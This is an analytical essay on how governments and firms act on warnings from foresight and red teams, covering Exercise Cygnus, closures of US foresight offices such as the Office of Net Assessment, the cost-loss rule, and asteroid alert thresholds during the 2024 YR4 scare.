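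Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) argues that Shell's scenarios also served to persuade governments and the public that big oil companies had a lasting role. Turnbull finds that Shell encouraged Britain to save energy partly to reduce the threat of nationalisation. The governments that Shell warned had reason to wonder whose interests the warning served. Wack's group concluded from its talks with them that they would react only after the event.

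Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted than its earlier ones but had far more effect, because senior leaders took more ownership of them. Leaders' ownership was still not enough until Shell had also trained its staff and redesigned its whole planning system.

### Rehearsing a pandemic in Britain

Covid-19 gave the public a rare chance to compare crisis exercises with a real crisis. From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency services and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official report, written in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic,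 and listed 22 detailed lessons. The government did not publish it until October 2020, months after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy.

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials relied on a 2011 influenza strategy, which assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did. They therefore planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and had little reason to plan for mass testing, quarantine or closing down the economy. When Covid-19 arrived, the government largely abandoned the strategy.

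The assumption also shaped risk estimates. The National Risk Register of 2017 estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that any other new infectious disease could kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

Planning for flu was reasonable, since flu had caused all the large respiratory pandemics of the previous hundred years. But the Inquiry objected that nobody asked what would happen if the next one were different. It blamed groupthink among the scientific advisers, who had little freedom to disagree and few outsiders to challenge them, and ministers who did not question the advice enough. Jeremy Hunt, who took part in Cygnus as health secretary, told the Inquiry that he had shared the assumption that the next pandemic would be flu. Hunt and others learned from Cygnus that hospitals would run out of beds, but the exercise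 could not correct that assumption because its own scenario was a flu pandemic.

However, officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016 Exercise Alice dealt with an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). One recommendation was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantining patients' contacts with those of asking them to isolate themselves. In early 2020 Britain had no workable system for doing either on a large scale. A better choice of scenario would not have been enough if officials did not act on the lessons.

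On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists rehearsed their response to a scenario in which a family fell ill with an unknown pneumonia after visiting China, Reuters reported the following March. The exercise helped them develop the testing methods they needed a few weeks later. But South Korea had also changed its laws and testing rules after a MERS outbreak in 2015, and its good start against Covid-19 may owe much more to that outbreak than to the rehearsal.

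### Too little time in America

The US health department ran a larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Officials from twelve states and many federal agencies responded to an imagined flu that tourists brought home from China to Chicago. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. According to *The New York Times*, which revealed a draft report in March 2020, participants were confused about which agency was in charge, states went their own way on closing schools, and the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. The department lacked the money and the legal powers to lead the response. These findings would have applied to almost any severe respiratory virus, so basing the exercise on flu did much less harm here than in Britain.

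The exercise came too late to be a fair test of whether the United States acts on its lessons. It finished on 16 August 2019, and China reported the first cluster of cases in Wuhan on 31 December. The British Inquiry's proposed timetable allows six months for an action plan, so the US plan would have been due in mid-February 2020. The government could not have built mask factories in that time under any procedure. The White House had also closed its pandemic directorate in 2018.

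The Inquiry heard that British officials had completed only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus when Covid-19 struck more than three years later.

### How a recorded lesson dies

Some lessons from exercises are not acted on because nobody is responsible for them. During Cygnus, local officials doubted that care homes and home carers could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. In England, councils arrange social care, private companies provide most of it, and the health department sets the policy. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to create the extra capacity. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a Covid-19 test. Researchers still dispute how many outbreaks this caused.

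Lessons can also go unfunded, because an exercise has its own budget but the changes it calls for must compete for money with services that people use every day. The health department could run Crimson Contagion, but only Congress could give it the money that the exercise showed it needed. A finding that an organisation is underfunded does little good if it is reported only to that organisation.

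The lack of a deadline can be just as damaging, because planning for an event that might come in any year will usually lose staff to planning for one with a set date. After Cygnus, the British government set up a board to improve readiness for a flu pandemic, but the Inquiry found that much of the pandemic work stopped when officials had to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some ministers told the Inquiry that the Brexit planning had made departments better at handling emergencies, which may be partly true.

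These weaknesses compound. Suppose a lesson needs an owner, money and a firm deadline, and has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of getting each. If the chances are independent, only about 34% of lessons will get all three, so an organisation can be fairly good at every step and still lose most of what it learned.

One product of the flu planning did survive. Officials drafted emergency legislation for a pandemic, and in March 2020 it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week. The draft had a clear owner, cost little and could be finished and stored until needed. Care capacity has none of these advantages and needs funding every year. Organisations may therefore keep the lessons that are cheap and easy to complete, regardless of their importance.

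### What the Inquiry asked for

Several of the Inquiry's ten recommendations, summarised by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2024), deal directly with forgotten lessons. The Inquiry recommends that each government in the UK publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months, and an action plan with specific steps within six. Each should also keep all the reports and plans in a single online archive, and report to its legislature on preparedness at least every three years. These measures would set deadlines and make it embarrassing to miss them, but would not provide funding.

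To counter groupthink, the Inquiry wanted the civil service to regularly use red teams from outside government to challenge the evidence and advice behind emergency plans. It also proposed an independent body, set up by law, to give governments strategic advice on "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect most of society at once. Hallett called this proposal the "most important" of the Inquiry's ten recommendations.

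A red team might well have asked why the plans covered only flu, but ministers could have left the question unanswered, as Israeli commanders did with notes from their devil's advocate. Ministers could also ignore an independent advisory body. The rules on publishing action plans may matter more than either proposal, because they oblige those who receive criticism to reply.

The government responded in January 2025. It agreed with most of the report but avoided creating the independent body (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). A week later, a minister told Parliament that the government accepted the need for independent challenge, including red teams (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Cabinet Office would do more to prepare for catastrophic risks, while individual departments would keep leading on smaller emergencies. The government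 also set up a single cabinet committee for resilience and ran a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

In June 2025, eleven months after the Inquiry reported, the UK Government listed the recommendation on regular preparedness reports as closed, but not yet those on red teams and on publishing the lessons of exercises. That November it opened a public dashboard showing which recommendations are still open, so the Inquiry's lessons now have the kind of visible record that those of Cygnus lacked. The Scottish Government (2026) reported strong progress on its share of the work in July 2026. It is unclear how far the UK Government had got with red teams by late 2026, or whether ministers had reconsidered the independent body.

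## Why are these teams closed, and what has protected the survivors?

Institutions can take years to act on an unwelcome lesson, and by then the team that supplied it may no longer exist. Since 2018 the United States has closed, merged or shrunk several of its best-known government groups that study discontinuous scenarios. The officials responsible cited waste, bias and duplication, while the teams' defenders suspected politics or short-sightedness. Much of the work is secret, so neither side can easily prove its case.

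### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

According to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger agreed in 1973 to create an office that would compare American and Soviet forces, a method called net assessment. A planner learns little from a count of Soviet tanks, for example, without an estimate of how many the Soviet army could keep in fuel and what weapons they would meet. The office looked twenty or thirty years ahead.

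Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from November 1973 to January 2015, under twelve defence secretaries, and told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom. They sent their findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that officials in between could not block or weaken them. The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10m to $20m a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report. It ran thousands of war games, often with the armed services or think tanks, and took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt.

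The office's influence depended on the defence secretary's priorities and on how well he got on with the director. In the early 2000s Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall for ideas on how to win wars quickly with precision weapons and better surveillance. Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over from Marshall in 2015, when the defence secretary, Ashton Carter, wanted studies of near-term threats as well as distant ones.

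On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, who had been defence secretary for less than seven weeks, signed a memo closing the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* reports that he moved its civilians to other jobs, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled its contracts. He also gave his deputy thirty days to produce a plan for rebuilding it in line with his priorities.

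The rebuilding took much longer. The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and its budget is also smaller, according to the reference entry *Office of Net Assessment*. By then its staff had spent seven months in other work. Some AI companies have also broken up their planning teams by reassigning staff.

The office's condition in late 2026 is hard to establish. The OSD Historical Office's register of senior posts, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), names no director of net assessment among the officials serving in July. The August edition (OSD Historical Office, 2026) still lists the post as one that Hegseth abolished "by administrative action", and records no restoration. The register leaves out many junior posts, so a smaller office may well exist at a lower level, which would fit the report of a downgrade. The only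 public evidence of funding is also ambiguous. In June 2025, between the closure and the restoration, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $3.5m for one of the office's research lines, according to *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* in HigherGov's budget database. Officials may have expected to rebuild the office, or may not have updated the request.

### Was the office worth keeping?

The closure saved very little, since even at $20m a year the office took about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850bn budget. A small budget would not justify keeping the office if its work was worthless, and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, called it "wasteful and ineffective". A month before the closure, he asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon still needed the office, and requested information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on a decade of contracts. Asking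 about the assessments was fair, since an office set up to produce them should be able to list those it has finished.

Other critics said the office had too often neglected the wars the Pentagon was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant ones that might never happen. But an office told to look decades ahead would have seemed irrelevant to a commander in Baghdad even if it was doing its job well.

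The contracts had also become a political grievance. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts To Famed Russia Collusion* (2025), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, complained that the office had paid a key figure in what the magazine calls the Russia collusion hoax, meaning the claim that Donald Trump's campaign worked with Moscow. A Pentagon account on X repeated the accusation the day after the closure. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that politics was at least part of the reason for the closure, citing the post as corroboration. The Hill's opinion piece *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) went further, calling the decision "vendetta-driven".

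The defenders' best evidence is the office's work on China. In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner, the office's analysts concluded that China was building the means to overturn the American-led order. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who now heads a defence think tank, asked why anyone would abolish such an office in a period "that looks a lot like the Cold War".

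The China forecast is one success among thousands of studies and games, and outsiders cannot count the failures. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official who admired Marshall's work, wrote in 2019 that some of it went to only one or two readers. The office also funded research at think tanks, so some of the people who protested may have lost work. Hegseth could have asked a few people with security clearances to read a sample of old studies and judge which had held up. Nobody has published such a review.

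### The end of Global Trends

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting team. The group's main job was to produce the *Global Trends* report every four years. The date comes from a press release by the director's office, ODNI (2025), and the reasons for the closure come from ODNI's fact sheet on the wider reorganisation.

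The fact sheet accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and serving as a channel for a "partisan political agenda". Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to pursue an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

These are two different complaints. A report that breaks analytical standards is bad whatever it concludes, but one that conflicts with the president's priorities may be bad or may be the kind of work a forecasting team exists to do. The American standards for intelligence analysis are public, so outsiders could test the first complaint if they had the draft, but the fact sheet doesn't quote the draft or name any standard it broke.

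Gabbard does not seem to have closed the Strategic Futures Group to save money. The fact sheet estimates that cutting back or closing four other bodies would save $7m to $40m a year each, but it gives no figure for the group. Dislike of speculative work may have mattered more. Gabbard told the agencies' research arm to invest in near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that "may or may not be relevant". She also cut back a biosecurity centre, saying that global health lay well outside her office's core mission.

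The record of *Global Trends* can be used to argue both for and against these teams. The November 2008 edition, which looked ahead to 2025, described a new and highly infectious respiratory disease that might emerge somewhere like China, where many people live close to animals. That was a good forecast, made eleven years before Covid-19, but it is hard to find anything the government did because of it.

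Gabbard has since left. Defense One reports that the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator, to replace an acting director who had cut staff further. It is unclear whether Clayton wants to revive the report.

### A school for critics

From 2004 to 2021, the Army ran a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that trained officers to act as red teams in their own units. Its main work was training, so its closure is unlikely to have been a punishment for an unwelcome report.

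One of its graduates, the blogger logos52, writes in *On Red Team's Closure* that red teaming is a core part of their professional identity but that the closure was "100% justified". Logos52 argues that the methods needed trained facilitators and long workshops that busy leaders didn't have time for, and that they often led to hesitation over dangers nobody could specify. Logos52 would have kept about 20% of the programme, for example by cutting long self-reflection exercises to half an hour of writing.

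The graduate also argues that AI models can now generate dozens of good objections to a plan in minutes, so officers mainly need the judgement to know which ones matter. AI probably does make objections much quicker to produce. But the Israeli commanders of September 2023 had already heard the objections they needed from several people and did not act on them, so having more might have changed little. The school was also trying to teach the very judgement the graduate wants officers to have. The 20% is a personal estimate, and the post does not compare how trained and untrained officers planned. Still, the account comes from someone who valued the training and had no obvious reason to run it down.

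### Two accounts of one reorganisation

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the White House set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence inside the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became national security adviser, the directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and Bolton merged the directorate into another one. People who were there disagree about whether that amounts to closing it.

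Beth Cameron, the office's first director, wrote in The Washington Post in March 2020 that Trump had closed it and that its absence had contributed to the slow response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, denied in the same newspaper a few days later that anyone had dissolved it. He wrote that Bolton had combined three overlapping directorates (arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and health) because the same expertise served all three. He thought the merged directorate was stronger and that the council's staff had grown too large.

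Both accounts can be true, since a merger can keep the experts and still remove the senior official whose only job was pandemics. It is much harder to say how much harm the merger did. Agencies were confused about who was in charge during the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise, which is consistent with Cameron's argument, but nobody ran the same exercise before the merger, so the confusion may have predated it.

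### What a law can protect

Hegseth, Gabbard and Bolton could all act without a vote in Congress. An office created by law is harder to abolish, but there are other ways to disable it.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on complicated scientific questions. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, those in the House called the office wasteful and hostile to their party's interests. The Pentagon's office faced much the same charges thirty years later. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, without needing to repeal the law that created it.

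Congress also created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, in 1983. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the office's director has reported on its tests. The office still exists and has a director in the 2026 register. But a June review by GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, found that large staff cuts the year before had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

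President Biden revived the pandemic directorate in 2021, and in late 2022 Congress passed a law creating a permanent White House pandemic office. In 2025, according to press reports, the new administration left that office almost empty.

### Closed and surviving teams compared

The table sets these cases beside teams from earlier in this account that have lasted.

| Team | Legal basis | Reports to | Budget | Who must use its work | Outcome |
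|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | Pentagon directive | Defence secretary and deputy | $10m–$20m a year | Nobody | Closed March 2025, restored lower down that October |
| Strategic Futures Group | Unit of the National Intelligence Council | The council's leaders | Not public | Nobody | Closed August 2025 |
| Army red team school | Army decision | Army training command | Unclear | Nobody | Closed 2021 |
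| Pandemic directorate | President's choice | National security adviser | Part of White House staffing | Nobody | Merged 2018 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of 1972 | Congress | Yearly vote of Congress | Nobody | Unfunded 1995 |
| Navy submarine security programme | Pentagon decision | Senior official outside the submarine programme | Separate research line | Nobody, but that official can order fixes | Still running in 2003, after 30 years |
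| Finland's Committee for the Future | Permanent committee | Parliament | Parliament's own | Ministers and legislators must discuss it | Running since 1993 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Government decision | Employment minister | $3.8m a year | Nobody | Running since 2010 |
| Pentagon weapons-testing office | Act of 1983 | Defence secretary | Yearly vote of Congress | Weapons programmes, before full production | Running with far fewer staff |
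| Federal Reserve stress tests | Act of 2010 | Board of Governors | The Federal Reserve's income | Large banks | Running, reformed 2026 |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Military order | Military intelligence | One civilian and some reservists in 2023 | Nobody | Running since the 1970s, without effect in 2023 |

### Do the explanations fit?

The Office of Net Assessment was vulnerable because any one secretary of defense could close it. The usual explanation is that it depended on one patron, but Marshall worked for twelve secretaries and cannot have been the favourite of all of them. Seventeen new secretaries took office between its founding and its closure. If each had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of wanting to close it, its chance of surviving all seventeen would be only 42%. At 1% each, it would be 84%. An office can therefore last for decades and then be closed by one new appointee,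 even if its work has not changed.

The timing of the closures supports this. Hegseth had been in his post for seven weeks, Bolton for a month and Gabbard for about six months, and the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding in the first year of a new majority. New leaders reorganise a great deal, so the pattern does not prove that they single out these teams. But it is awkward for planners, because governments such as Finland's and America's have timed their foresight reports to coincide with a change of leader, hoping that new leaders will consider them.

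The lack of a required user, someone who must at least respond to a team's work, fits the table best. None of the five closed teams had one, while three of the six survivors do. Banks cannot pay out capital that the stress test requires them to hold, and a weapons programme needs the testing office's report before it can start full production. But required users have good reason to push for an easier test, as large American banks have done, so a team that is safe from closure may be more exposed to capture. The other three survivors have no required user. The Canadian unit avoids comment on current policy, the Israeli one has no power over anyone, and the submarine team's sponsors wanted its findings.

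Unwelcome findings explain the closure of the Strategic Futures Group better than the other closures, since ODNI itself cited the draft's conflict with the president's priorities. They do not explain the closure of the Army school, which issued no findings. They also fit the Office of Net Assessment poorly, because its best-known recent work was on a war with China, which was not an unwelcome subject in Hegseth's Pentagon. The dispute over that office was about who had received its contracts.

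Nobody can rule out that these teams closed because their work got worse, though this is the explanation their defenders like least. Grassley suspected it, Gabbard's staff alleged it, and the Army graduate described something close to it. Old teams can go stale, and a team that nobody has to listen to could decline for years before anyone noticed. To test this, independent readers would have to grade a sample of each team's reports from different decades without knowing their dates, and compare them with reports from teams that stayed open.

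Eleven cases are too few to settle whether required users protect a team. If required users made no difference and the five closures had fallen at random among the eleven teams, the three teams with such users would all have survived about 12% of the time. Anyone who tries four unrelated explanations that each apply to three of the teams has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one that applies only to survivors. The teams are also not a random sample. Most are American, and journalists, auditors or former staff chose to write about them. The sample leaves out small offices that closed without press coverage and unremarkable ones that survived.

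A team's label as "closed" or "survivor" can also change quickly. In 2021 the School of International Futures included the United States among eight countries with foresight worth copying, partly because of the Strategic Futures Group's work. A 2024 table would have counted the Office of Net Assessment as a survivor after 51 years, and its direct line to the defence secretary would have seemed to be what protected it.

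## When should an unlikely warning trigger action?

A team that survives still has to persuade someone to spend money preparing for an event that will probably not happen. The standard test is to act if the event's probability multiplied by the loss a precaution would prevent exceeds the precaution's cost. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes a version in which the precaution prevents the whole loss, so the user should act whenever the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss. A farmer who can save a crop from frost for a tenth of its value should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

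Most precautions prevent only part of a loss. Suppose extra flood defences cost a city £20m a year and would halve the £10bn loss from a great flood, saving £5bn. They pay for themselves if the yearly probability of the flood is above 0.4% (£20m divided by £5bn), or a return period of 250 years. At a probability of 1% they save an average of £50m a year, and at 0.1% only £5m.

The rule counts a pound lost in a disaster the same as a pound spent on prevention. If a £10bn loss would bankrupt a city, the city should act at a lower probability than the rule suggests, for the same reason people buy house insurance even though it costs more than their average claim.

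### When the probability is a guess

Estimates of the chance of an event with no record can easily differ by a factor of ten. Suppose half of a mayor's advisers put the yearly chance of the flood at 0.1%, half put it at 1%, and the mayor finds both equally credible. The average is 0.55%, so the defences save an expected £27.5m a year and are worth buying. A mayor who instead used roughly 0.3%, about three times the low estimate and a third of the high one, would wrongly reject them. The high estimate matters more because it accounts for most of the expected loss. The defences are worth buying as long as the high estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

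Suppose a year's research would show which camp is right. If the defences are a yearly expense that the mayor can cancel, such as extra rescue crews, there is no reason to wait, because the mayor can hire the crews now and let them go if the low figure proves correct.

If a barrier costs £200m at once and protects the city for the next ten years, the mayor should wait a year, provided it can still be built then. Building now brings an expected net gain of £75m. Waiting brings £125m, because the mayor spends nothing if the true figure turns out to be 0.1%, and if it is 1% the barrier still saves £450m over the remaining nine years. If the builders can start only this year, the mayor should build now, because waiting would mean having no barrier.

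### Why people who accept the rule still do not act

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one. Up to 90% of his warnings would then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

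Roulston and Smith then assumed that people obey warnings less often when forecasters issue them at lower probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%, however low the plain rule would set it. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But that version treats high and low forecasts as equally common, and forecasters almost never give a rare disaster a 60% chance. When the event is rare and the public is impatient, raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%. A team that warns about tail risk therefore can't improve its credibility much by waiting until it is surer.

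The model assumes that false alarms make people less obedient, but real people may be more patient than the villagers. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, and found little sign that the first false alarm had kept people at home for the second storm. Two storms in one summer are a mild test of patience, though. A city that acts at exactly the 0.4% threshold will appear to have wasted its money in 249 years out of 250, on average.

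The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would suffer the loss. In the flood example, one department pays the £20m, while the £5bn saving goes to households, firms and insurers. The official who called for the spending is blamed in every dry year. Often nobody clearly has the authority to decide, as with the care homes that worried local officials during Exercise Cygnus.

A trigger deals with these problems because people agree in advance on how probable an event must be to justify action, who will act, and where the money will come from. An official who then raises the alarm is following an agreed rule and has less to fear if nothing happens. Bank capital requirements work partly this way, and some AI companies have published capability thresholds meant to do the same.

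### The alert rules for asteroids

Planetary defence, the effort to find asteroids that might hit Earth and prepare for them, has some of the clearest triggers for action. Two bodies that the United Nations endorsed in 2013 share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency chairs, brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. IAWN and SMPAG give their thresholds in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

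| Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | IAWN issues a warning |
| Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | SMPAG starts planning possible space missions |
| Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | Preparations begin on the ground |

A warning costs almost nothing to send, so under the plain cost-loss rule IAWN would send one at odds far below 1%. The two groups chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and because individuals and governments can understand the figure. The 20-metre limit reflects the asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, which was only about 18 metres across but injured more than 1,500 people. The groups did not specify who should begin the preparations on the ground.

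### The alert over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and an Italian group, separately calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) is the fullest account of what followed. Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's planetary defence office, interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed about 900 emails. The office commissioned this review of its own work, but the public notices confirm the main dates.

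| Date (2024–25) | Chance of impact | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Well below 1% | NASA's calculation centre alerted the planetary defence office |
| 22 January | 0.5% to 1% | The office told its superiors that the figure might reach 1% |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notified other US agencies, including the disaster agency FEMA |
| 29–30 January | 1.3% | IAWN notified SMPAG and the UN's space office, which told member states |
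| 31 January and 5 February | 1.3%, then 1.6% | SMPAG met and decided it was too early to plan missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN and NASA sent the all-clear |

The probability of impact rose before it fell because better observations narrowed the range of possible paths, and Earth at first stayed within that range. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1.3% of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described this rise and fall as an expected pattern. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December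 2032* (2025) had explained beforehand that the figure could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

This was the first such warning outside an exercise, and it went out two days after all three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%. Kelly Fast was both acting head of NASA's planetary defence office and IAWN's coordinating officer, so it was clear whose job it was. A new American administration had taken office a week earlier, and wildfires had closed the NASA laboratory that houses one of the calculation centres. One of the centre's analysts kept working from his home in Idaho, and the two European centres provided a check on his results.

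At a meeting in Vienna, IAWN (2025) also decided in advance to send further notices if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. The chance had dropped below 1% by 21 February. IAWN watched for a few more days to be sure and then issued the all-clear (IAWN's *Final Notification*, 2025).

### A threshold that did not bind

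The trigger for planning space missions worked less well. SMPAG acknowledged on 31 January that its threshold was an impact chance above 1% and a size above 50 metres. The asteroid had a 1.3% chance of impact and was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres across. SMPAG nonetheless decided to wait and promised to reconsider by early May. As Borzych points out, its thresholds are guidance and do not oblige anyone to act. Later measurements put the diameter at about 61 metres (Farnocchia 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*), so the asteroid had met the size condition all along.

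SMPAG had a good reason to wait, because each week of observations narrowed the range of possible orbits with little downside. That advantage would have ended in spring, when telescopes on Earth would lose sight of the asteroid until June 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), which reports a search of old images for earlier sightings, concludes that this would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in May, waiting for better evidence would have meant giving up the option to deflect the asteroid.

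Waiting three months, until May, would also have used up much of the time available to build a spacecraft. A team at NASA calculated that one launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, the engineer who led the analysis, concluded that nobody could build one that fast with current technology. Although the asteroid trigger reliably leads to a message, SMPAG's *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018), which is meant to set out how the agencies would respond to a credible threat, was still a draft seven years later, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

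Some astronomers also heard too late. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have measured the asteroid until about 29 December, but its three operators were away for the holidays and did not know it mattered. One of NASA's telescopes in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but its users had not heard either. A radar measurement might have ended the scare within days, though Borzych thinks this was unlikely in the time available. By the cost-loss rule, the threshold for texting a radar operator should be far lower than for notifying governments. In April 2025 IAWN tried an automatic alert at level 1 of the Torino scale, the lowest level of concern, which asteroids reach two or three times a year.

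### How triggers go wrong

The asteroid case shows that a trigger can get information to the right people quickly, but in that case nobody had to spend much money or give up any power. Triggers for expensive action have worked less well.

A threshold can be so high that it almost never triggers action. In 2017 the World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme for poor countries, financed partly by bonds whose buyers would lose money if it paid out, so strict terms suited them. For Ebola, the scheme required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, almost all of them there, and the insurance paid nothing. The asteroid threshold for preparations on the ground, a 10% chance of impact, is also untested, since the two most worrying asteroids of the past 25 years peaked at 2.7% and 3.1%.

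People can also manipulate the measure. In early April 2003 Chinese officials reported a dozen cases of the respiratory disease SARS in Beijing, but a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that a single hospital had about 60. A high count can bring travel restrictions, so a government that supplies the figures has a reason to keep them low. Asteroid estimates are much harder to distort, because the observations are public and three centres calculate the odds independently. The centres' estimates still ranged from 0.5% to 0.99% on 21 January, and the 2017 rules do not specify which centre's figure counts.

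Sometimes the indicator is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked flu outbreaks by how widely they had spread, regardless of severity. On 11 June it declared the top phase for a new strain of swine flu that proved mild for most people. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at that phase, and ended up with far more doses than they used. The asteroid rules can instead leave a risk uncovered. By June 2025 the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3%, higher than the peak for Earth, and debris from such an impact could threaten satellites. But IAWN has no mandate to monitor lunar impacts, so no threshold applied. In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out the lunar impact (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar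 Impact*).

Leaders may also try to rewrite a trigger when it is about to be met. In May 2009, with swine flu spreading, Britain, Japan and other countries urged the WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. Their argument was sound, but they made it when the declaration was about to cost them money, and anyone who dislikes the next trigger could do the same. Institutions should still allow exceptions, since SMPAG was probably right to wait in 2025, but each exception should come with public reasons and a date for the next decision, as SMPAG's did. Changes to the threshold itself should take effect only after the current alert ends.

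### What a usable trigger needs

A usable trigger needs a measurable indicator, a named decision maker, a prepared action and a rule for standing down. The table applies these four requirements to IAWN's warnings and to the invented city's flood defences, in the version where the city can hire and dismiss rescue crews.

| Requirement | Asteroid warning | Flood defences (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable indicator | Chance of impact above 1%, from three centres | Yearly chance of a great flood above 0.4%, averaged over three independent estimates |
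| Named decision maker | IAWN's coordinating officer | The city's finance director |
| Prepared action | A notice to a fixed list of recipients | A signed contract for the crews and £20m in reserve |
| Rule for standing down | Notice when the chance falls below 1% | Two yearly estimates in a row below 0.3% |

The city needs a lower threshold for standing down than for starting. If both were 0.4%, an estimate that wavered between 0.39% and 0.41% would make the city hire and dismiss crews every year. IAWN can use 1% for both because a second notice costs it nothing.

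The prepared action is the hardest requirement to maintain, because a reserve of £20m is an obvious target for a finance director with a deficit. If the city spends it on something else, the indicator will still work and the director will still have authority to act, but there will be no money for the crews.

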